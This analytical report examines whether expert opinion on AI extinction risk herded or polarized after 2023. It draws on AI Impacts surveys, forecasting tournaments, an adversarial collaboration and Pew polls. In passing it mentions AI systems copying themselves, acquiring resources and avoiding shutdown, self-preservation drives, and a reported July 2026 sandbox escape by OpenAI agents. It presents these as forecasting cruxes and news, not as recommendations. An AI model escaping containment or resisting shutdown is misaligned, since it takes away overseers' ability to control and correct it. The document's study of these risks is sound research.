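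A reputational cascade is harder to rule out, because people caught up in one would voice alarm in public and admit their doubts only in an anonymous survey. Low survey estimates of the risk are compatible with this, but they would mean that the public alarm had persuaded few of the researchers who heard it.

The share of respondents who put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023. This fall is more informative than the unchanged median of 5 per cent, which is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it seems. In 2023, another 42 per cent of respondents put the probability below 5 per cent, and 20 per cent put it at 5 or more but below 10. The median would have stayed below 10 even if the top group had grown to nearly half of the sample. Because that group was already that close to half in 2022, a slight rise in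 alarm would have been enough to push the median up to at least 10.

The ten-point fall is unlikely to be sampling luck, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 percentage points. A bigger worry is that many people did not finish the 2022 questionnaire. Only 559 of its 738 respondents answered the main question on risk, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If everyone who left early in 2022 would have given less than 10 per cent, the share giving at least 10 per cent that year would have been about 36 per cent. Even that extreme assumption turns the fall into a rise of only a point or two, so the surveys are stronger evidence against a large rise in alarm than for a real fall.

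Group polarization does not fit the results well either. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. If discussion had strengthened this majority's view, the average probability of an extremely good outcome should have risen. It fell slightly, along with the probability of an extremely bad one, as people moved toward the middle of the scale.

Many researchers also had both hopes and fears about AI. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. These researchers would be hard to place in either of the camps journalists described.

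Concern about AI grew mostly before the warnings. The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, then by 2 points over the year of the letters. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, in which 36 per cent thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Many people in the field already took such dangers seriously when Hinton and Bengio went public.

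AI Impacts asked AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. In 2022, 59 per cent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and in 2023, 55 per cent did. The drop is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the quarrel had made ordinary researchers more dismissive of worried people.

### The questions about extinction itself

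"Extremely bad" could cover many things, so AI Impacts also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent to the 2023 survey received one of three versions of this question. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the medians and means, and Grace and colleagues give the share of respondents who answered 10 per cent or more.

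| Cause or period named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The medians for the first two versions were the same in 2022 as in 2023, so these questions also show no rise in the typical estimate. They provide little evidence about whether estimates fell, because in 2022 only 149 people answered the version about AI advances in general and 162 answered the version about control. A share from a sample that small has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

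The estimates are higher than those on the main question, which had a mean of 9 per cent. One likely reason is that on the main question people had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, so they could give more to extinction only by giving less to the others, while people asked only about extinction could name any number.

The median answer was also higher for the version about control than for the version about AI advances in general. If both groups held the same beliefs, it should have been no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Describing a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, which is the effect Ng had in mind when he wrote about tsunamis. The medians differed by five points, as much as the mean answer to the main question changed between 2022 and 2023. Comparisons between years are therefore safe only where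 the wording stayed the same, as it did for the main question. AI Impacts did change the order of some questions in 2023, which may have had a small effect.

### Human-level AI seemed closer

Researchers took some account of the events of 2023. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Other respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, and that date moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

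These dates depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance within 10 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three pairs, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) pointed out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement, so different reasonable choices can produce different dates. AI Impacts published his code with *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* so that anyone can try other choices.

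The wording of the question affected the results even more than the processing did. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and named the years, and their answers put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. The other half received fixed years and named the probabilities, and their answers put it 34 years away. The size of the change between surveys is therefore uncertain, but the direction is clear. Among people who named the years, a comparison that needs no curves shows that answers about high-level machine intelligence fell by about 12 years between 2022 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8 to 17.

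Grace and colleagues checked whether the new pool of respondents could explain the change by comparing people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58 per cent of the 2023 participants, with the rest. The two groups' forecasts differed by about three months for high-level machine intelligence and about six years for the automation of every occupation, far too little to account for shifts of 13 and 48 years. Their opinions on risk were also similar.

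So researchers took in the news about what AI could do without becoming more afraid. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, began to warn of catastrophe after deciding that powerful AI was closer than they had thought. Neither response is irrational. The main question already assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so a person can expect it sooner without changing their view of what it will do. But someone who expects safety research to need several decades has a reason to worry more if the date moves closer.

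Grace and colleagues note that the margin of error was narrower in 2023 because the sample was larger, and that individual predictions had not converged. This counts against herding as an explanation for the change in forecasts, since researchers who were copying one another's excitement about ChatGPT should also have made more similar predictions.

### How fast should AI progress?

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers which speed of global AI progress up to 2028 would make them most hopeful about humanity's future, if all projects sped up or slowed down together. The question was new that year and closely related to the dispute over a pause. Of the 675 who chose one of the five speeds, 4.8 per cent said much slower, 29.9 per cent somewhat slower, 26.9 per cent the current speed, 22.8 per cent somewhat faster and 15.6 per cent much faster.

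The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* presented these answers as undecided, which is fair because no option attracted even a third of respondents. The answers were fragmented but not split into two camps. Scored from 1 for much slower to 5 for much faster, they have a mean of 3.15 and a variance of about 1.3. An even spread across the options would have a variance of 2, and a population divided equally between the extremes would have a variance of 4.

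The distribution of answers is better evidence of whether respondents split into camps, because the variance alone can't rule that out. The most popular choice was "somewhat slower", and each faster option drew fewer people than the last. The answers have a single peak, without the gap at the current speed that two camps would have left. Four-fifths of respondents chose one of the three middle options.

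Seven months after the pause letter, about a third of these researchers wanted AI to progress more slowly. Fewer than one in twenty wanted it much slower, while three times as many wanted it much faster. AI Impacts had not asked the question before, so nobody can tell whether the letter made researchers more or less supportive of slowing down.

They agreed much more about safety research. When asked how much society should prioritize it, 70 per cent said more than now (34 per cent much more and 36 per cent more), 22 per cent said about the same and 8 per cent said less or much less. The variance on the same kind of scale is about 1.0. Some researchers must therefore have wanted both faster progress and more work on safety, a combination missing from the picture of "doomers" fighting accelerationists.

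### Objections to the questions and the sample

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He said that not every researcher assumes that anyone will build high-level machine intelligence, and that almost any answer to a question based on that assumption could support an alarming headline. He wanted careful analysis of each risk instead of guesses.

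Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, so at least one survey should ask. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, she added that people had often assumed nobody in the field was worried, which even unreliable guesses can disprove. Grace also wrote that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction.

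Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the main question but not to the three versions about extinction, which do not assume high-level machine intelligence and still produced higher estimates. His broader complaint may well be right about the level of the estimates, but it is a much weaker objection to the trend, because the same wording would have pushed answers in the same direction in 2022 and 2023.

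Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part and complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. But when AI Impacts named loss of control as the cause, the median answer was twice as high, so vagueness does not seem to have inflated the other answers.

Another problem is that someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible may write 1 or 5 per cent because tiny fractions feel unnatural. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace replied that a person with a true estimate of 0.0001 per cent would round it to 0 or 1, and would have no reason to choose 5. She also pointed out that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher answers,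 although practice with small probabilities ought to have made theirs lower. This is weaker support than it seems, since they may have thought about the subject because they were already worried.

The 85 per cent of researchers who did not respond could matter more than the wording of the questions. In the 2023 sample, 58 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. If people with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, which is plausible, they would make up only half of the field. Any stronger bias would put the true median below 5 per cent.

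AI Impacts has a good reply to the objection that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Some respondents said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These researchers are unlikely to have responded out of fear, yet their median answer on the extinction questions was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample. Only 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought about the subject a great deal, so committed safety researchers can't have been more than a small part of the sample.

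Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share working in industry was 61 per cent as large among respondents as among non-respondents, but industry and academic researchers gave the same median. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to take part, and researchers with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10 per cent on extinction, twice the figure for Europe and North America. Correcting for the lower participation in Asia would raise the overall estimate.

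Some people declined to take part because of their opinions, as Dietterich had. When AI Impacts asked people who ignored the 2024 survey why they had done so, 12 answered, and two said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected from such research. If sceptics became more inclined to refuse after the publicity of 2023, the true estimates for that year were even lower than reported, which strengthens the case against an alarm cascade.

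Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that the survey attracted junior people with fewer emails to answer. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed less likely to respond, but seniority made little difference to the answers. The missing conferences matter more for measuring polarization, because the AI ethics researchers who denounced the pause letter publish there. The survey could find a single broad peak of opinion among machine-learning researchers and miss a separate group with different views.

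### Two clusters of beliefs among 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found what looks like the opposite result. He asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning to rate their agreement with nine statements about AI from 1 to 5. Those who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. People who rejected those statements were more likely to expect advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. Field called the two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

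These clusters of beliefs do not have to be clusters of people. Suppose 100 researchers answer two questions on a five-point scale. On each question, 10 choose 1, 20 choose 2, 40 choose 3, 20 choose 4 and 10 choose 5, and each researcher gives the same answer to both. Sorting is perfect, because you can tell one answer from the other, but there is only one peak, in the middle. If instead half the researchers choose 1 and half choose 5 on each question, and the two answers are unrelated, both questions have two peaks but there is no sorting.

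Field's figures look more like the example with one peak, though they aren't conclusive. The variance of the answers was about 1.4 on whether the risks are overstated and 1.7 on whether people can always turn AI off, both less than an even spread would produce. The sorting was also loose, since Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

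The two outlooks overlapped on the question most relevant to policy. Field found that 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements. They may have thought that the public alarm was excessive but that the problem still deserved researchers' attention. Schneier's reading of the extinction statement was similar.

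Some of the sorting also came from the way Field found his respondents. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about 10 per cent responded. Most of the safety researchers came through a fellowship in Cambridge that he had attended. Every average he reports for this group is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered. They averaged 1.6 on whether the risks are overstated and 1.3 on whether people can always turn AI off, compared with 3.3 and 2.9 for academics. The gap between seven safety researchers and everybody else would by itself create a correlation of about 0.14 between answers to the two statements, more than half of what Field required for a link.

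The low response rate could distort the result in either direction. Field acknowledged that people interested in safety may have been more likely to take part, which would make the 77 per cent too high. People with strong opinions of any kind could also have been more likely to respond, which would exaggerate the difference between the two outlooks.

He offers one clue about how the outlooks might have formed. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest, which is the pattern limited argument pools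 would produce.

But if ignorance of the arguments explained the disagreement, reading them should have reduced it. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, including an essay by Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely moved afterwards, and he could not show that any text had an effect. A short text may be too little to change opinions, or the worried respondents may have learned the terms because they were already worried.

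### Surveys since 2024

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace was still promising the results soon, but they had not appeared by March 2026. The comparison on identical questions therefore ends in October 2023, because the other surveys published since then used different questions and samples.

The largest survey, from University College London, is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices" represented them, and included an open question about what worried them most. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote that the answers differed greatly from the headlines about existential threats. An open question captures what comes to mind first, so a researcher who mentions misinformation may still put the chance of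 extinction at 5 per cent. AI Impacts, comparing the survey with its own rival one, reported that the response rate was only 4 per cent.

The London survey also found that researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). In Field's sample, safety researchers were the most worried group and the most likely to believe that existing methods could produce AGI. Expecting powerful AI therefore does not reliably indicate whether a researcher is optimistic or worried about it.

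Estimates also depend on how quickly people expect AI to improve, so researchers who seem to disagree about the danger may actually disagree about the speed of progress. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid.

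People who work on extinction risk give much higher estimates than other researchers. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. That is five times the usual median among AI researchers. The organizers had invited people who already considered the risk important enough to work on, so the higher figure does not show that researchers had changed their views since 2023.

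Event audiences can be even more self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted one of AI Impacts' extinction questions. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. The attendees were more worried than the leaders of the field, although the two surveys' questions were not identical.

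The summit's attendees also disagreed widely, with estimates ranging from 5 to 95 per cent and the middle half between 14 and 50 per cent. If group polarization were strong, like-minded people who had talked to one another for years should have come to agree more closely. On average, the attendees even leaned slightly against spending more on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, while most wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

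## When sceptics and worried forecasters argued with each other

Surveys record people's opinions, but not whether those opinions would change after weeks of arguing with someone who disagrees. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can make better predictions, has tested this twice. In 2022 it ran a large tournament on threats to humanity. In April and May 2023, just after the pause letter became news, it brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and asked them to work out why they disagreed.

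### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT was released. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and price changes a year or two ahead. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second round of debate. Finally, the merged teams read one another's forecasts and arguments and could revise again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the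 process.

The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for explanations that teammates found useful. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so for these it used what Hadshar, writing with the institute, calls reciprocal scoring. Participants earned more if they correctly predicted what the other participants would say, which gave them a reason to learn what the other side thought, though not to agree with it.

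Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the first and last median forecasts in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 per cent, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

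Karger did not put much weight on the narrowing. He thought the experts might have been responding to news, because people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time. Dropouts may also have contributed. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

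Some of the arguments were unproductive. Karger recalled experts basing their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters replying that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format, in which feedback on a forecast could take more than a week and teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

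The two groups gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004 per cent, for extinction by natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long record, so the experts were not gloomier about everything. The groups also agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the various dangers, both gave AI the largest share.

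### Two months of argument in 2023

Readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never seriously engaged with the case for AI risk, or that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these suspicions with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

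Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament: nine superforecasters and two experts. All eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent and had explained their reasons well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The team expected them to give estimates above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

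The work lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group and had to summarize that person's position. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in a few times when written discussions became combative.

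The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 per cent among the concerned participants. The two groups' forecasts did not overlap at the start or the end. The highest sceptic forecast was 3 per cent at the start and the lowest concerned forecast was 4 per cent. At the end, those figures were 2 and 2.4 per cent.

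Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised theirs, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error. Three of the six who became less worried said it was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. One of them halved an estimate of 60 per cent, partly because of a public statement by most of the field's leading figures.

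Herding is harder to detect from extinction estimates because the same warning could raise one person's estimate and lower another's, even if both believed it completely. Someone who already thought that AI might kill everyone could take the famous scientists' warnings as good news, because they improved the chances of preventing it.

### Where the disagreement lay

Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement between the two groups. When the project ended, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on both sides, and each group described the other's case much as the other group did. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out, and that killing everybody is hard, and the concerned participants attributed both points to them. The concerned participants stressed how fast AI was improving and how hard it was to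 align, and the sceptics knew that these were their arguments. Most people in each group were satisfied with the other group, so the two sides seem to have argued without the hostility of the public dispute.

The groups' main disagreement was not about the next few years. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change participants' minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

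The sceptics put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at about 1 per cent. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that if it did happen, the sceptics would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1 to about 1 per cent, which would still be far below the concerned group's estimate. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the kind of real-world demonstration that the sceptics said they found more persuasive than theory, although breaking out of a sandbox does not by itself meet all three conditions.

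The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could align AI, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Years of news could therefore change the views of only one group, or of neither.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90 per cent chance and the concerned participants 88 per cent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

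The groups' forecasts were much closer when they looked a thousand years ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether AI would cause human extinction, halve the population, or reduce people's average well-being to below 4 out of 10 in that time. The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one of these at 40 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 30 per cent. Karger took this to mean that both sides were worried but disagreed about when the harm would come.

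That is only partly right, because the question now covered a much longer period and also included outcomes far milder than extinction. A sceptic could expect AI to make people miserable in 2700 and still think that it would never wipe them out. But severity alone doesn't account for the gap. On a separate question about the chance of AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity before 2100, the median concerned participant said 32 per cent and the median sceptic 1 per cent.

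Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups started from different assumptions that had little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants started from the observation that large mammals on most continents often died out after a more intelligent species arrived. The tournament gives some support to the idea that a general outlook shapes these views, because participants who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about pandemics and nuclear war.

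Some sceptics gave low estimates of the risk but were still concerned about it. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote.

### Did either group herd or polarize?

The table shows the medians from both studies. Forecasts in the tournament were for extinction alone, while those in the collaboration were for the slightly broader existential catastrophe, so the rows are comparable only within each study. The last column is the worried side's odds divided by the sceptical side's.

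| | Sceptical side | Worried side | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, first forecast | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 | 13 |
| Tournament, last forecast | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |
| Collaboration, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 333 |
| Collaboration, last forecast | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 208 |

If herding had been strong, the gaps should have mostly disappeared. Participants could see what others believed, had months to think about it and, in the tournament, could win money for predicting others' beliefs. Their views moved only a little closer in both studies. Cascades should be weaker anyway among people who state probabilities and explain their reasons.

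Participants in the 2023 project expected to follow their own side. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its members' peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that if people they trusted changed their minds, participants would infer that important new evidence had emerged. Such inferences could start a separate information cascade in each group.

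Under the theory of group polarization, both gaps should have widened, but neither did. The tournament's superforecasters moved slightly further in the direction they already leaned, but the experts moved against their own leaning. The tournament's second stage put like-minded people together, which could have made it a good test of the theory. However, the change from the first median to the last combines the effects of that stage with those of the merged teams that followed, so any early movement apart could have disappeared by the end.

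The 2023 collaboration is a much weaker test, because Rosenberg and colleagues made sure that participants heard the other side's arguments. They paired opponents, had each person restate the other's case and gave the sceptics reading material that argued against their view.

Deliberative polls have similar features. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them to find out what ordinary citizens would think if they had time to study an issue. A random sample of people reads balanced briefing papers, talks in mixed groups with a moderator and questions experts. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein observed that opinions in these polls change but do not systematically become more extreme, and suggested that the moderators and balanced material help explain why. The calm result of the 2023 project is therefore weak evidence of what happens when worried researchers talk mostly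 to one another, as they usually do.

The choice of participants limits both tests. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people because they disagreed, so the gap of 25 points is not an estimate of how divided researchers or forecasters are. The sceptics had already been through the tournament and needed an estimate below 1 per cent to join the study, so anyone the tournament's arguments had persuaded would not have qualified. The concerned participants came from a community in which many people have built careers on reducing this risk. Eight weeks were unlikely to move either group far, and people with weaker opinions might have moved more.

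People in other fields rarely abandon their positions in such projects either. Among the scholars surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent said the work had changed beliefs, 24 per cent said it had not and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

### Reasonable people with different starting points

Both sides might have responded sensibly to the arguments and still disagreed because they started so far apart. At 0.10 per cent, a sceptic's odds of catastrophe are about 1 to 999, while at 25 per cent a concerned participant's are 1 to 3. Moving the sceptic to 25 per cent would take evidence about 333 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Arguments that most participants had already heard could hardly provide evidence that strong.

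The two groups were about equally stubborn when measured by the logarithm of the odds, which treats equal multiplications as equal steps. The sceptics multiplied their odds by 1.2, covering about 3 per cent of the distance to the other side, and the concerned group divided theirs by 1.33, covering about 5 per cent. In percentage points, however, the concerned group moved 250 times as far as the sceptics.

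The problem with this reading is that an opponent's opinion is evidence too. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners cannot disagree if they share the same prior and have common knowledge of one another's rationality and current estimates. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. People with different priors can go on disagreeing, but each still needs a reason to trust their own prior over that of eleven careful people who understand and reject their arguments.

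Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, gave a less charitable explanation for the tournament participants' failure to converge. They thought it would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence like Bayesians, but made sense if participants were seeking to confirm what they already believed. People can do this more freely on distant questions, where nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they noted that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

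The first observation fits the charitable reading just as well. Two people can agree about next year's AI systems but disagree about what a far more powerful system would do, so their forecasts diverge only at long range. The second is better evidence of bias, since people who had listened carefully should have known roughly what others thought. Superforecasters were better at guessing this, but Hadshar points out that their advantage came from predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasting together.

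### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares each group's probabilities with what happened. The first three rows are scores on standard tests of AI models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

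| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold had been 2035 and the experts' 2030. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

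*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on AI tests. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters were still guessing too low.

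Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the scores as a whole do not show that the worried side was right. The experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters had, and their forecasts there were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts' general expectation of rapid change made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of any long-run risk.

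The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's. Taking the median helps only when people make different mistakes, so the participants can't all have been copying one another.

Faster progress should still worry anyone whose low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median was 1 per cent, up from 0.225 per cent without that assumption, and the experts' was 6 per cent, up from 2 per cent. The superforecasters' median rose by a larger factor, but the gap between the groups grew from about 1.8 percentage points to 5. Sceptics who accept that they misjudged the speed of AI progress may therefore still disagree widely with worried forecasters about the risk.

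### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

A quick comparison suggests that experts have since moved toward the superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13 per cent. The institute's 2026 panel answered nearly the same question, and its medians were 2 per cent for slow AI progress and 10 per cent for rapid progress. These fall roughly between the two 2022 figures, even though AI improved faster over those four years than either group had predicted.

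But these are probably different kinds of experts. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of its superforecasters. A panel with fewer people from that movement would probably give lower estimates even if nobody had changed their mind. Estimates from the people most worried about AI have not obviously fallen. At the February 2026 summit of AI safety leaders, the median estimate for all causes was 25 per cent, close to the concerned group's figures in 2023.

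MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts which AI risks were most severe and who should deal with them. It used a different method, Delphi, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Agreement reached this way is hard to interpret, because experts may revise their answers after reading a good argument or simply because they see that they are far from the average.

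The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better suited to measuring change because it is designed to follow experts over time. Comparing answers from the same people would separate changes of mind from changes in who takes part. The panel would also need to follow sceptics and worried experts separately to show whether the gap between them is narrowing.

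## What public opinion polls show

The American public became more worried about AI in 2023, although AI researchers' estimates of the danger did not rise. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 to 52 per cent. Concern rose among old and young, Republicans and Democrats. The parties then moved in opposite directions, and by 2025 this had closed the gap between them on this question.

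### One question in six polls

These figures come from the non-partisan Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which gives the results of a question Pew has asked six times. Pew asks whether AI's growing role in everyday life leaves people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
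|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 version of the question also described AI as computer programs that learn to do human tasks. The wording has stayed the same since December 2022, so the poll from that month is the best baseline. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reported its 11,004 responses, collected about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reported 11,201 responses, collected two months after the extinction statement. With samples that large, sampling error does not explain a 14-point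 rise.

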